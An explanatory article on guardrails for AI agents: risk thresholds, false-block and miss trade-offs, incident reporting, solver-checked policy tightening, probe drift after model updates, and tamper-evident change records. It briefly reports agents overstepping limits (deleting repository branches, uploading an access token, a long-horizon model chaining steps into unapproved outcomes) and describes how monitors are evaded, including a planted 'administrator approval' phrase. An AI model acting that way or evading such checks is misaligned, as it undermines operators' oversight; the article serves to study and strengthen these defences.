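# Adaptive safety thresholds for AI systems: policies that tighten after incidents and can still be audited

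## Guardrails, thresholds and incidents

In AI engineering, a guardrail is a check outside the main model that allows a proposed action or output, blocks it, or escalates it to a person for a decision. Guardrails matter most for AI agents, systems in which a language model works through a task by calling tools to read files, query databases, send email or move money. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of guardrails, describes them as monitors that inspect an action before it executes. Microsoft's documentation for the models it sells through its Azure cloud lists four places for them: the user's input, the agent's call to a tool, the tool's response and the final output. An email or payment has to be stopped at the tool call at the latest, because the last two checks run after the tool has acted.

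A guardrail's safety policy consists of the rules, numeric thresholds, classifier (the model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable) and written instructions for any model that judges actions, which together determine the guardrail's decisions. When something goes wrong, operators revise the policy by hand or let software write the new rule. The revised policy usually allows less than before. Whoever is responsible for the system also needs the policy to be auditable, so that people can inspect, test and reverse each change.

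### One email through the guardrail

*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026) describes a case in which an agent acting for an employee proposes a follow-up email to the technology chief of a possible competitor. The attachment is a confidential document with financial projections and market plans, and nobody has formally approved its disclosure. The guardrail receives the proposed tool call, including the recipient, text and attachment, before the email goes out.

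A guardrail can first apply explicit rules. A typical rule, from *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026), requires approval for email to an outside recipient who is not on a trusted list. Anyone who has the list can predict the decision, but on its own the rule treats a brochure and a confidential market plan alike. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, add that the harm often lies in a sequence of actions. Reading a database and sending an email are each innocuous, but doing one after the other may leak data. To catch this, a guardrail needs a record of the agent's earlier steps.

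That record can feed a risk score, a number from 0 to 1 that a detector gives to an action, where higher means more suspect. In one of the policies that Kaptein and colleagues propose, the score for an outside email is the sensitivity of the most sensitive data the agent has touched so far, divided by the top of the scale. An agent that has read a level-3 document on a five-level scale would get 0.6. An action that sends nothing outside gets 0. Where several policies bear on the same action, the scores combine as

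v = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

with one p for each policy. A second policy with a score of 0.2 would lift the total to 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68. Kaptein and colleagues interpret v as the probability that the action violates at least one policy. This holds only if the violations are independent of one another; two detectors that react to the same attachment would in effect count it twice. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so it leaves open how well such scores match real violations.

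*Springdrift* (2026), which presents a system for running agents over long periods, gives a full worked example of how the system scores an external email. The detector rates five features of the message, each by its importance and by how far the message departs from the standard. Internal web addresses and technical details add 20 points each, tone and choice of recipient add 12 each, and credentials add nothing because the email exposes none. The total is 64 out of a possible 125, or 0.51. The system rejected the email because the threshold, i.e. the risk score at or above which the guardrail blocks an action, was 0.50. A second, lower threshold of 0.30 marks messages for modification. A small difference in a subjective rating can therefore change the outcome: if the detector had rated the departure in tone at 3 instead of 4, the score would have been 0.49 and the email would only have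 needed changes.

Rules and scores then lead to a decision. *RATION* (2026) blocks a call that breaks an explicit rule. If a call exceeds a limit on the agent's activity, it holds the call while the agent reconsiders. It allows all other calls. *DreamGuard* (2026) has three similar outcomes: pass, hold and block. The guardrail in the shadow-memory paper recommended immediately blocking the email with the market plans, getting prior approval from the legal and compliance departments, and redacting the attachment.

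Guardrails also misjudge whether to block an action outright or ask a person to confirm it. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) reports a case in which an agent proposed an address that would forward all-staff mail to an outside vendor. The guardrail detected the risk and asked for confirmation. According to the paper's labels, it should have issued a refusal that no user can override, because the address would have created a permanent feed to the vendor.

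### False blocks and missed harms

A guardrail can make two kinds of error. It can stop a harmless action, which is a false block (or false positive), or allow a harmful one, which is a missed harm (or false negative). The invented counts below cover 1,000 outgoing emails, 20 of which are harmful.

| Threshold | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, allowed (missed harms) | Harmless, blocked (false blocks) | Harmless, allowed |
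|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 975 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 4 | 40 | 940 |
| 0.3 | 19 | 1 | 180 | 800 |

Lowering the threshold makes the guardrail stricter, so it stops more harmful emails but also blocks more harmless ones. Reducing both errors at once requires a better detector. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 stops six more harmful emails and adds 35 false blocks. Lowering it again to 0.3 stops three more but adds 140 false blocks, about 47 for each harm prevented, because the remaining harmful emails score much like ordinary ones. A low false-block percentage can also mislead. At 0.5 the guardrail stops only 4% of harmless mail, yet 40 of its 56 blocks are mistakes because harmless mail is so much more common.

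Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports false-block and miss rates for a guardrail in daily use in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The system automatically allows edits inside the project folder and a fixed list of operations that cannot change anything, such as reading a file. A classifier judges the rest against more than twenty block rules. Its first stage is a quick filter instructed to err towards blocking. The filter had a false-block rate of 8.5% on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees and missed 6.6% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the filter flags. With both stages, the false-block rate fell to 0.4%, but the miss rate rose to 17%. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and escalates to the user.

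The 17% miss rate represents about nine misses in 52 actions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%, so it is much less certain than the false-block rate. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of the same system on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a considerably higher miss rate, particularly because of file edits that the system did not monitor. Changing the threshold would not catch those edits, because the detector never scores them.

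Escalating to a person does not remove the trade-off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among routine permission requests. The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. They worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at stake, and the company was assessing its own product. Even so, a guardrail that escalates often probably relies on attention that people do not have.

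### What counts as an incident, and how anyone finds out

For the operator of a guardrail, an incident is a recorded case in which the system did harm, or nearly did, through an action the policy allowed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how official definitions vary. The public AI Incident Database includes near harm. The definition used by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, requires actual harm, and the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" mostly does too. California's SB 53 covers injuries and catastrophic harm, but also cases where a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if no harm follows. If the email with the market plans is sent but bounces because of a typing error in the address, the AI Incident Database could count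 it and the EU definition would probably leave it out, although it is as useful for repairing the guardrail as a completed leak.

Providers use layers of automated monitors to detect incidents. Fast classifiers screen inputs and outputs as they occur, slower ones re-examine what the fast ones flag, and periodic log reviews look for failures that both missed. These monitors still miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. Providers may learn of harm spread thinly over many people only through complaints or the press. Investigators then need logs to reconstruct what the agent did, which permissions it had and what the operator had recently changed. Anthropic keeps an internal incident log of this sort. Its entries include an agent that deleted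 remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

Records of this quality are scarce outside the companies that hold them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases depend on published or volunteered reports, and that outsiders cannot analyse developers' internal ones. Legal reporting duties do not fill this gap. According to Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, the EU's duties cover only high-risk systems and general-purpose models with systemic risk, and nobody has a mandate to publish the reports together. California's duty, like New York's from 2027, applies to a handful of frontier developers, and as of May 2026 no other jurisdiction required AI-specific reports. The public databases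 therefore draw on news, which favours sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow, diffuse ones. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, acknowledges that its own data omit unreported cases and over-represent large English-speaking companies. Near misses are the least well covered, because AI has no widely used system for collecting them, whereas mature high-risk industries collect them routinely.

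Mengesha and colleagues explain that an incident count mixes willingness to report, amount of use and harm per use, so a rising count does not show that a system has become more dangerous. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They estimated that these entries represented two cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, because some entries cover many cases. One such entry is based on an OpenAI statement about its users. A policy that tightened in proportion to these numbers would respond to disclosure as much as to danger. It would also reflect only one of the guardrail's two kinds of error, because blocking a harmless email does not produce an incident.

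### Keeping up and staying open to inspection

Since incidents are few, an operator will want the policy to learn from each one quickly, but the properties that let a policy adapt also make it harder to audit. Kaptein and colleagues require a policy to be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same score, so that an auditor can reproduce any decision from the stored record. A fixed list of rules easily meets this requirement, and reviewers who have read it once know what is in force. A policy that rewrites itself may change faster than anyone can check, and the reasons for its changes may be unreadable.

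Fixed policies, however, go out of date under distribution shift, a change over time in the inputs or behaviour that a guardrail has to handle. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case, in which the company gave limited internal access to a model that works on its own for very long periods. Many existing controls judged one action at a time, and earlier models had tended to stop when they ran into a restriction. The new model kept trying, and some of its sequences of individually acceptable steps led to outcomes that nobody would have approved. Tests before deployment had not captured this behaviour. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session, and restored limited access after replaying earlier failures against the new safeguards. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic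 AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists agents that keep changing themselves under such drift as an open challenge.

A well-documented example of the opposite failure comes from network security. Cloudflare, which carries and filters web traffic, uses a machine-learning detector to score each request by whether a bot sent it, and its customers block requests based on the score (Cloudflare, 2025). Because attackers change tactics quickly, software rebuilt one of the detector's configuration files every five minutes and sent it to the whole network. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled this file with duplicate entries. The file normally contained about 60 features, but it now exceeded the limit of 200, and the software that read it crashed. An older version of the system instead gave every request a score of zero, which marks a bot, so customers with rules against bots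 saw large numbers of false blocks. Good and bad files alternated at first, and the engineers suspected an attack. Core traffic recovered after about three hours, once they had stopped the automatic updates and restored an earlier file by hand. The detector was not a guardrail for AI agents, and the fault was an ordinary database error, but a safety policy that updated itself on the same schedule would also leave five minutes to review each change.

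Slower updates would not make every change readable. Retraining a classifier changes a large set of numerical weights, and a reviewer cannot find reasons in them. Even deliberate improvements have effects that are hard to foresee. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked Claude Code's guardrail with synthetic cases, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Those new misses could be found only by running both versions on the same cases, not by inspecting the change.

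Automatic changes can be easy to follow if they are simple enough. After each intervention, *RATION* multiplies the relevant activity limit by 1.5 to avoid interrupting the agent again at the same level. Anyone can calculate that three interventions raise the limit to almost 3.4 times its starting value. But the policy loosens the limit each time, and by the same factor whether the activity that triggered the intervention was harmless or the start of a leak.

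## What it means for a policy to become stricter

Most edits to a safety policy are harder to interpret than a change to a numeric limit. To tell whether an edit makes the policy stricter, a reviewer has to compare, case by case, what the policy allowed before the edit and what it allows after.

Each case pairs a situation with an action that the agent proposes in it. Kaptein and colleagues treat a policy as a function of the agent's identity, the steps it has taken so far, the proposed action, and a shared record of what the organisation's other agents have done. All of these except the proposed action are part of the situation. Emailing a brochure after reading a public web page is therefore a different case from emailing the same brochure after reading a confidential deal file, and a policy may allow one and block the other.

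Let A(P) be the set of all pairs that policy P allows. A change from P to P′ is a tightening if A(P′) is a proper subset of A(P), meaning that P′ allows nothing new and rules out at least one pair that P allowed. *Progent* (2025), a system that controls which tools an agent may call and with which arguments, and *Automatically Tightening Access Control Policies with Restricter*, by Wu, Jenkins and colleagues, use nearly the same definition, but both also accept the case in which nothing changes.

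Some guardrails can also escalate an action to a reviewer for approval, so the definition of "stricter" has to cover escalation. If an escalated action counts as "not allowed", replacing a block with escalation leaves the set of allowed pairs, A(P), unchanged, even though a hurried reviewer may now let the action through. It is safer to rank allow above escalate and escalate above block, and to call a change a tightening only if it moves some pairs down and none up.

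### Four kinds of email

Suppose a guardrail checks only whether an email's recipient is inside or outside the company and whether the email has an attachment. Its only rule blocks attachments to outside recipients. An agent then emails a salary file to all staff, and the operator decides to block attachments to inside recipients too. The operator could add a second rule or change "outside" to "inside" in the existing one. The email counts in the table are invented.

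| Case | Emails per day | Existing policy | Second rule added | Existing rule overwritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside, no attachment | 600 | allow | allow | allow |
| Inside, attachment | 200 | allow | block | block |
| Outside, no attachment | 150 | allow | allow | allow |
| Outside, attachment | 50 | block | block | allow |
| Total blocked | | 50 | 250 | 200 |

Adding the rule tightens the policy, because the two cases that remain allowed were both allowed before. Overwriting the old rule blocks the salary file but reopens the route by which the confidential market plans could leave the company. The old policy and the overwritten one each allow something the other blocks, so neither is stricter and the two are incomparable. The block rate still rises from 5% to 20%, which looks like a strong tightening to anyone who watches only that figure.

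Containment is a demanding condition because the new policy must not allow any case that the old one blocks. This rules out one of the four possible combinations of decisions for each case. If someone drew two policies at random over n cases, the new one would be contained in the old with probability (3/4)ⁿ, which is 32% for four cases and less than 6% for ten. Real edits are not random, but an edit that changes many decisions at once is unlikely to be a tightening unless its design guarantees it.

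*Progent* sorts policy changes into only two categories. It classes a change as an expansion if the new policy would permit even one tool call that the old one did not, so the overwritten email rule would count as an expansion even though it also adds blocks. This is sensible for a safety check, because an operator needs to know about the newly permitted call no matter how many others the new policy blocks.

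### Which edits tighten

Lowering the threshold on a fixed detector never allows a new action. If the operator lowers the threshold from t to t′, every score below t′ is also below t, so the new allowed set is contained in the old one, and the two are identical if no action scores between the two values. This holds even for a very inaccurate detector, as long as it gives each action the same score before and after the change. The combined score v of Kaptein and colleagues has a similar property. Each additional policy multiplies 1 − v by a factor between 0 and 1, so v never falls, and at a fixed threshold the guardrail never allows an action it previously blocked.

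Whether a new deny rule makes a policy stricter depends on how the rule language resolves conflicts. Wu and colleagues work with Cedar, an open-source language for access rules from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Cedar denies a request unless a permit rule covers it, and a forbid rule that applies always overrides a permit rule. A new forbid rule can therefore remove requests from the set Cedar allows but cannot add any. The same is true of adding a condition to a permit rule, because the rule then covers only the requests it already covered that also meet the condition.

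The program Restricter tightens policies by adding conditions to their rules. It reads a log of past requests and looks for permissions that nobody has used. For example, members of a conference's programme committee may read every submitted paper, but the log shows that each reads papers only in their own area. Restricter adds the condition that the reviewer's area must match the paper's, which preserves every access in the log. In two case studies, it found suitable general conditions for six of eight rules that the researchers had deliberately made too loose. The log cannot show whether someone will need an unused permission next month, so a change proven to tighten the policy may still block legitimate work.

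Adding a condition makes a permit rule stricter but a forbid rule looser. For example, "forbid attachments to outside recipients" blocks more than "forbid attachments to outside recipients if the file is marked confidential". The length of a rule book is therefore a poor guide to its strictness.

Written instructions for a language model that acts as judge lack this structure. Suppose an operator changes "block confidential material going to outsiders" to "block confidential material, such as financial projections and market plans, going to outsiders". The judge may now stop more projections but let a customer list through, because the list resembles neither example. *What Can Be Enforced?* reports an experiment that suggests how much a few words can change a judge's decisions. The experiment appended a short phrase to the text under review, claiming an administrator's prior approval, and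 left the underlying item unchanged. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of eleven judge models. However, the experiment used only 35 harmful items, and the phrase was an attack hidden in the material, not a change to the judges' instructions.

Retraining a classifier gives every action a new score. Training aims to reduce average error, so the new version may allow actions that the old one blocked. By this definition, the strengthened classifier in Claude Code is incomparable with its predecessor, because each caught attacks that the other missed. An operator who needs every blocked action to stay blocked can keep the old classifier running and block whatever either version flags, but the guardrail then makes the false blocks of both. A tighten-only policy, whose automatic changes may restrict but never relax, has to be built from edits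 that guarantee blocked actions stay blocked.

### The same threshold on a different model

The guarantee for a lower threshold assumes a fixed detector, but a detector can change without anyone editing the policy. The strictness of a setting can therefore differ from the strictness of its effect. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how large this difference can become for probes. These are small linear classifiers that read a language model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a prompt. When a provider releases a new version of the model, the probe receives different numbers, although its own weights and threshold have stayed the same.

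Shire and Kim trained each probe on data from 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and set the threshold to flag 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts. They then kept the probe and threshold fixed while running the same test prompts through the model and its successor. The main results cover 16 updates of public models, two of which were tested on two datasets, for a total of 18 comparisons. Each comparison used five separately trained probes and 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts into one set for choosing the threshold and another for testing it. They classed a guardrail as failing closed if its false-positive rate at least doubled after the update, and as failing open if the rate fell to half or less.

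AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose two harmful prompts score 0.6 and 0.7 and two harmless ones score 0.2 and 0.4. AUROC is 1, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 blocks only the harmful prompts. If an update adds 0.2 to every score, AUROC is still 1, but the same threshold now also blocks one of the harmless prompts.

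When Mistral-7B v0.1 was replaced by its instruction-tuned version, the guardrail's probe flagged many more prompts at the same threshold, as though someone had lowered the threshold sharply. The false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, and the share of harmful prompts flagged rose from 39.6% to 79.1%, while AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.9170 to 0.9112. These higher rates do not establish a tightening in the sense of containment, because some prompts that the probe used to flag may now pass.

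The update from version 0.1 to 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct had the opposite effect. The false-positive rate fell to about one eighteenth of its former level, and the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUROC again barely moved, from 0.9776 to 0.9733. An operator who monitored only AUROC would have seen two small dips of similar size, and would have missed both the large increase in false blocks after one update and the loss of about half the guardrail's detection after the other.

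Ten of the 18 comparisons failed closed, one failed open and seven stayed within a factor of two. This does not show that updates generally make guardrails stricter. Four of the ten were close enough to a doubling that their uncertainty ranges include it. Eight of the ten came from a first group of updates, mostly from a base model to its instruction-following version, which the researchers chose without a written rule. In a second group of nine, selected by a rule fixed in advance, two failed closed and one failed open. The direction also depended on the probe's input. When the probe used the hidden state at the last position instead of an average over the user's words, two more updates in the second group failed open and none failed closed, although the model layer was also reselected for this variant. All the models were open-weight and had at most 9 billion parameters.

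Checks based on AUROC would have missed nearly all of this. A published benchmark's AUROC-based criteria for outdated probes flagged none of the 18 comparisons. Shire and Kim instead estimated the new false-positive rate from stored harmless prompts. Over 156 comparisons at different layers of the first group's models, this estimate flagged 91.8% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, and cleared 89.8% of the rest.

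Recalculating the threshold on the same stored prompts brought the false-positive rate back to within about 2% of its target in all nine comparisons in the first group. After the large Mistral shift, this meant raising the threshold, which would look like a loosening in a log even though it only restored the intended false-positive rate. Detection was then 35.1%, slightly below its original 39.6%. The stored prompts also need protection, because anyone who can write to that file can loosen the policy without changing a rule. When high-scoring harmful prompts made up ten of the 1,000, the recalculated threshold was so high that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

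### Proving that a new rule set allows nothing new

For explicit rules, software can check containment over every possible request, where tests cover only a sample. The software searches for a counterexample, a request that the new policy allows and the old one blocked. For the overwritten email rule, a counterexample has to satisfy

not (inside and attachment) and (outside and attachment).

An outside email with an attachment does so, and the edit fails the check. For the version with a second rule, the formula is

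not (inside and attachment) and not (outside and attachment) and (outside and attachment),

which contradicts itself. No counterexample can exist, so the edit allows nothing new. Real rules involve numbers, text patterns and membership of groups, and the search then requires an SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories"), a program that works out whether any values can make such a formula true. *Progent* builds one formula for each tool from the conditions on its arguments and passes it to a solver.

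AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents an open-source tool that compares two Cedar policies and returns one of four verdicts: equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable. In its worked example, a photo-sharing application has a rule that lets owners view and comment on their own files, and lets anyone do so with image files that are not private. A developer splits this into three shorter rules for readability, one of which forbids access to private files. The tool reports that the new version is less permissive, although the two look alike. The forbid rule overrides the owners' permission, so they can no longer open their own private photos, a difference that a handful of tests could easily have missed. When the developer replaces the forbid rule with an exception in the rule on public images, the tool reports that the new version is equivalent to the original.

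AWS also used Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, to prove that the translation from rules to formulas is correct. If the tool confirms that a property holds, it holds for all requests, and if the tool reports a violation, at least one request violates the property. The guarantee covers only what the rules permit, so the tool can correctly identify a tightening that nobody wanted, as it did in the photo example.

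AWS sells a comparable check for permissions in its cloud. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes an editor in which a user can compare an edited policy with the existing version and see highlighted any statement that grants new access. AWS's *Checks for validating policies* describes two limits. In rare cases the solver cannot determine whether an edit grants new access, and the check then fails by default, so someone may have to review a harmless edit by hand. The check also uses only the information in the two policies, so it cannot, for example, look up whether an account belongs to a particular organisation. The same limit would matter for an email rule that refers to a separate list of trusted recipients. Adding an address to that list would loosen the policy, but a comparison of the rules would show no change.

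The same technology is available for AI agents. AWS customers can place Cedar policies at a gateway between an agent and its tools, and the gateway blocks every call unless a policy permits it. When customers describe a rule in plain English, AWS generates candidate policies and uses automated reasoning to look for ones that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. The gateway enforces the resulting Cedar policy, which a solver can analyse, rather than the English description.

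### Where such proofs stop

*What Can Be Enforced?* uses the example of an assistant that handles email and payments under three policies. It must never email personal data to an unapproved recipient, it must keep the day's payments to any one recipient under a cap, and it must send nothing after the user revokes its access. A guardrail needs only a running total to enforce the cap and a flag to enforce the revocation. Whether an email contains personal data depends on its meaning, so a fallible judge has to decide.

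A solver can represent the judge's answer as a yes-or-no variable. It can then prove that, whatever the judge answers, a new rule set allows nothing that the old one blocked, provided that both versions receive the same answer for the same email. That condition fails if the operator replaces the judge along with the rules. Even when it holds, the proof is no evidence that the judge recognises personal data.

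The paper's main theorem on enforcement also assumes correct answers. It identifies the policies that a guardrail can enforce without ever interfering with compliant behaviour, given that it must decide before each irreversible action. These are the policies whose violations all become evident at some definite step, as long as the guardrail's memory can track them. The cap is violated at the payment that exceeds it. The policy "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" has no such step, because a missing confirmation might still arrive. The guardrail cannot recall a payment already made, and if it blocks the payment, it obstructs an agent that would have confirmed.

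When the judge is fallible, the guarantee no longer holds, and the policy has to trade false blocks against missed harms. For a single decision, this trade-off has a best attainable curve that no combination of rules using the same information can improve on. The paper tested 23 judge models on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. With thresholds calibrated to miss no more than 5% of harmful items, every judge had to block everything. At a limit of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of harmful items and blocked 78% of harmless ones. The result at 5% is probably due as much to the small sample as to the judges, because the calibration method needs at least 19 harmful examples to certify any threshold at that level, and each half of the data contained about 17.

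A solver can also fail on explicit rules if they keep complicated records. The paper proves that if rules can use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero, no program can determine for every rule set whether it could ever block anything. A program that always decided containment could answer this question by checking whether the policy that allows everything is contained in the rule set, so no comparison tool can handle every case in such a language. The paper also identifies a restricted language in which the question is decidable, where counters can only rise and each guard compares a counter with a fixed number. This language can express payment caps, quotas and revocation.

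Even a correct proof of containment has a further limit, because containment compares policies situation by situation, but blocking an action changes which situations arise next. Suppose a policy caps payments to one recipient at 1,000 euros a day, and an agent proposes paying someone 700 euros and then 500. The guardrail allows the 700 and blocks the 500. If the operator then adds a rule against single payments above 600 euros, the policy is stricter, but the guardrail blocks the 700 and allows the 500, because the recipient has not been paid anything that day.

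Agents may also respond to a block by trying something else. *What Can Be Enforced?* reports an experiment that ran the same 389 tasks with and without a guardrail while attackers tried to misdirect the agent. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the guardrail and five succeeded only with it. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, which intervened less often, the counts were 29 and 22. Adding a guardrail can only make a policy stricter, yet some attacks succeeded only with it in place. The paper attributes these to changes in the agent's behaviour after a block, although some may be due to ordinary variation between runs of a language model.

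In a larger set of 949 runs per condition, the guardrail with the smaller judge reduced successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4%. It did so by blocking 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. No one could have predicted how the agent would respond to those blocks from the logs of runs without a guardrail, because none of its calls were blocked in those runs.

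## What makes a policy change auditable

A proof that a new rule set allows nothing new settles only one question about a policy change. Suppose a new rule stops an agent from sending out payslips. An internal auditor, a regulator or a customer may then want to know where the rule came from and whether anyone checked its side effects. A policy change is auditable if people outside the team that made it can answer six questions from evidence:

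- What exactly changed?
- Which incident prompted the change?
- Who, or what software, proposed it, and who authorised it?
- Which past decisions would have come out differently under the new policy?
- Can someone reproduce an old decision under the version then in force?
- Has anyone altered the record since?

Auditability is one of ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents that came out of an international scientific meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026. It requires that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while the agent runs and afterwards. Developers should log inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected, and the organisations that deploy agents should protect these logs against tampering. The principle covers what agents do, but if the guardrail's policy also changes, an agent's log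 is hard to interpret unless it identifies the policy version that applied to each action. The operator also needs equally good records of how the policy changed from one version to the next.

### Logging, transparency and interpretability

A system can keep good logs even if its decision policy is unreadable. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a system that investigates suspicious logins on a large computer network. A trained neural network picks each investigative step from five options, using 64 numbers that summarise the part of the computer network around the alert. For every decision, the system logs the state of the computer network, the chosen action, the time and the policy version. An investigator can therefore establish which version acted and on what information, and operators can return to an earlier version by changing one setting. But the neural network's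 weights contain no readable rule, and the explanation for the human analyst comes from a language model that did not make the decision.

Transparency, meaning openness to the public, does not require logs or readable rules. An operator could publish its classifier's weights but keep no record of what the classifier blocked. Outsiders could test the current version, but they could not find out why it differs from last month's. A policy is interpretable if people can understand how it reaches its decisions. A private file of ten plain rules is interpretable even if an administrator overwrites it after every incident and keeps neither the old rules nor the reasons for replacing them.

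A policy change can be audited without being made public. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define the practice as rigorous verification by third parties with secure access to non-public information. They argue that transparency alone is not enough, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Operators have a further reason to keep guardrail rules confidential, because an attacker who knows that a rule applies above 20 recipients can avoid it by writing to 19.

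Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when those no longer hold. If a policy changes after every incident, the auditor would at least have to name the version examined, and someone would have to decide which later changes are small enough to leave the finding valid.

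### One complete change record

A change record is the stored account of one policy change. The fictional record below concerns the agent that emailed a salary file to all staff. The operator chose a narrower fix than blocking every internal attachment.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record and time | Change 412, 9 March 2026, 14:20 UTC |
| Versions | Policy 31 becomes policy 32 |
| Exact change | Adds rule MAIL-07: "If an email has more than 20 recipients, block it if an attachment carries the label 'payroll', and escalate it if the label is unreadable." Removes nothing. Where rules disagree, the stricter outcome applies. |
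| Direction | Tightening; a solver found no newly allowed request |
| Scope | All agents with access to email |
| Incident | Incident 98, 6 March: agent sent salary file to all staff. Link to the logged tool call, which policy 31 allowed |
| Reason | Existing rule on attachments covered only outside recipients |
| Proposed by | Rule-writing program, version 2.3, with the instructions and incident report it received |
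| Authorised by | Head of payroll, by name |
| Tests | Must block: the incident email and four variants. Must allow: a payslip to one employee. Must escalate: a mass email with an unreadable label |
| Effect on past cases | 30,000 emails from 30 days: 11 newly blocked (2 harmful, 9 harmless), 26 newly escalated, none newly allowed |
| Software | Identifiers of the exact guardrail build and of the program that reads labels |
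| Reversal | Restore policy 31; head of payroll decides; review due 9 June |
| Integrity | Hash of record 411, digital signature, reference to the last hash published outside the company |

Many of these fields follow the design of *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks what AI agents propose in hospital administration, such as sending a patient's referral to a nursing home. Every ClinGuard rule has a stable identifier, a version number, an accountable owner and tests that software can run. The tests include cases in which the rule must abstain because information is missing. Such cases are easy to forget when writing rules, and they are why MAIL-07 needs an instruction for unreadable labels.

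The link to the incident lets a reviewer check that the rule would have stopped the email and consider whether the rule is too narrow. For example, MAIL-07 would not stop an agent that sent the salary file to one wrong colleague. The separate fields for proposer and authoriser matter when a program writes the rule, since an entry naming only the program would leave nobody answerable for the nine harmless emails.

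The figures on past cases come from a replay test, which runs the proposed policy on logged cases. They are reliable only if the log contains the information the policy checks. In one of ClinGuard's tests, a check for a required screening form raised an alarm on all 200 unaltered proposals because the patient records in the dataset never included that form. Likewise, if the company's email log had not stored attachment labels, a replay of MAIL-07 would have escalated every mass email with an attachment.

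To reproduce an old decision, an auditor needs the information the guardrail had at the time, as well as the rules. Wu, Nagori and colleagues require a snapshot of this information taken before the agent makes its proposal, and a record of the exact software build that produced the verdict. For an email guardrail, the snapshot would have to include any list the rules refer to, such as trusted recipients. Otherwise an auditor who reran a decision from March might use the list as it stood in October.

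### How a hash chain exposes later edits

Anyone who can edit the record could replace the name of the person who authorised the change. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short string called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and with a modern function nobody can in practice find two texts with the same hash.

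Call the records r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, and the hash function H. The log computes

h₁ = H(r₁), h₂ = H(h₁, r₂), h₃ = H(h₂, r₃),

and stores each hash with the next record. The check then works as follows:

1. Someone edits r₂ after r₃ is already in the log.
2. An auditor recalculates the hashes from the beginning. The value of h₁ is correct.
3. The edited r₂ gives a new value for h₂, which differs from the value stored with r₃.
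4. The mismatch shows that someone has changed r₂ or the hash stored after it.

The forger could avoid the mismatch by recalculating h₂ and every later hash. Wu, Nagori and colleagues verified a chain of 100,000 entries in 656 milliseconds on one workstation, and recalculating the hashes should take a similar time. A chain therefore offers little protection if it is held entirely by the people it is meant to check.

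ClinGuard adds safeguards that should be harder for a forger to control. The component that checks proposals signs each entry with a secret key, which a forger would also need. The operator must also periodically publish the latest hash to an outside witness, who can then notice if a rebuilt chain no longer contains it. This also catches truncation, where someone deletes the last few records and leaves a shorter but valid chain. Entries newer than the last published hash remain exposed, so an operator who publishes once a day could lose up to a day of records unnoticed. Wu, Nagori and colleagues also require storage that cannot be overwritten and a read-only copy for the institution's oversight staff. They consider a blockchain unnecessary within one institution because it would cost more without strengthening the guarantee.

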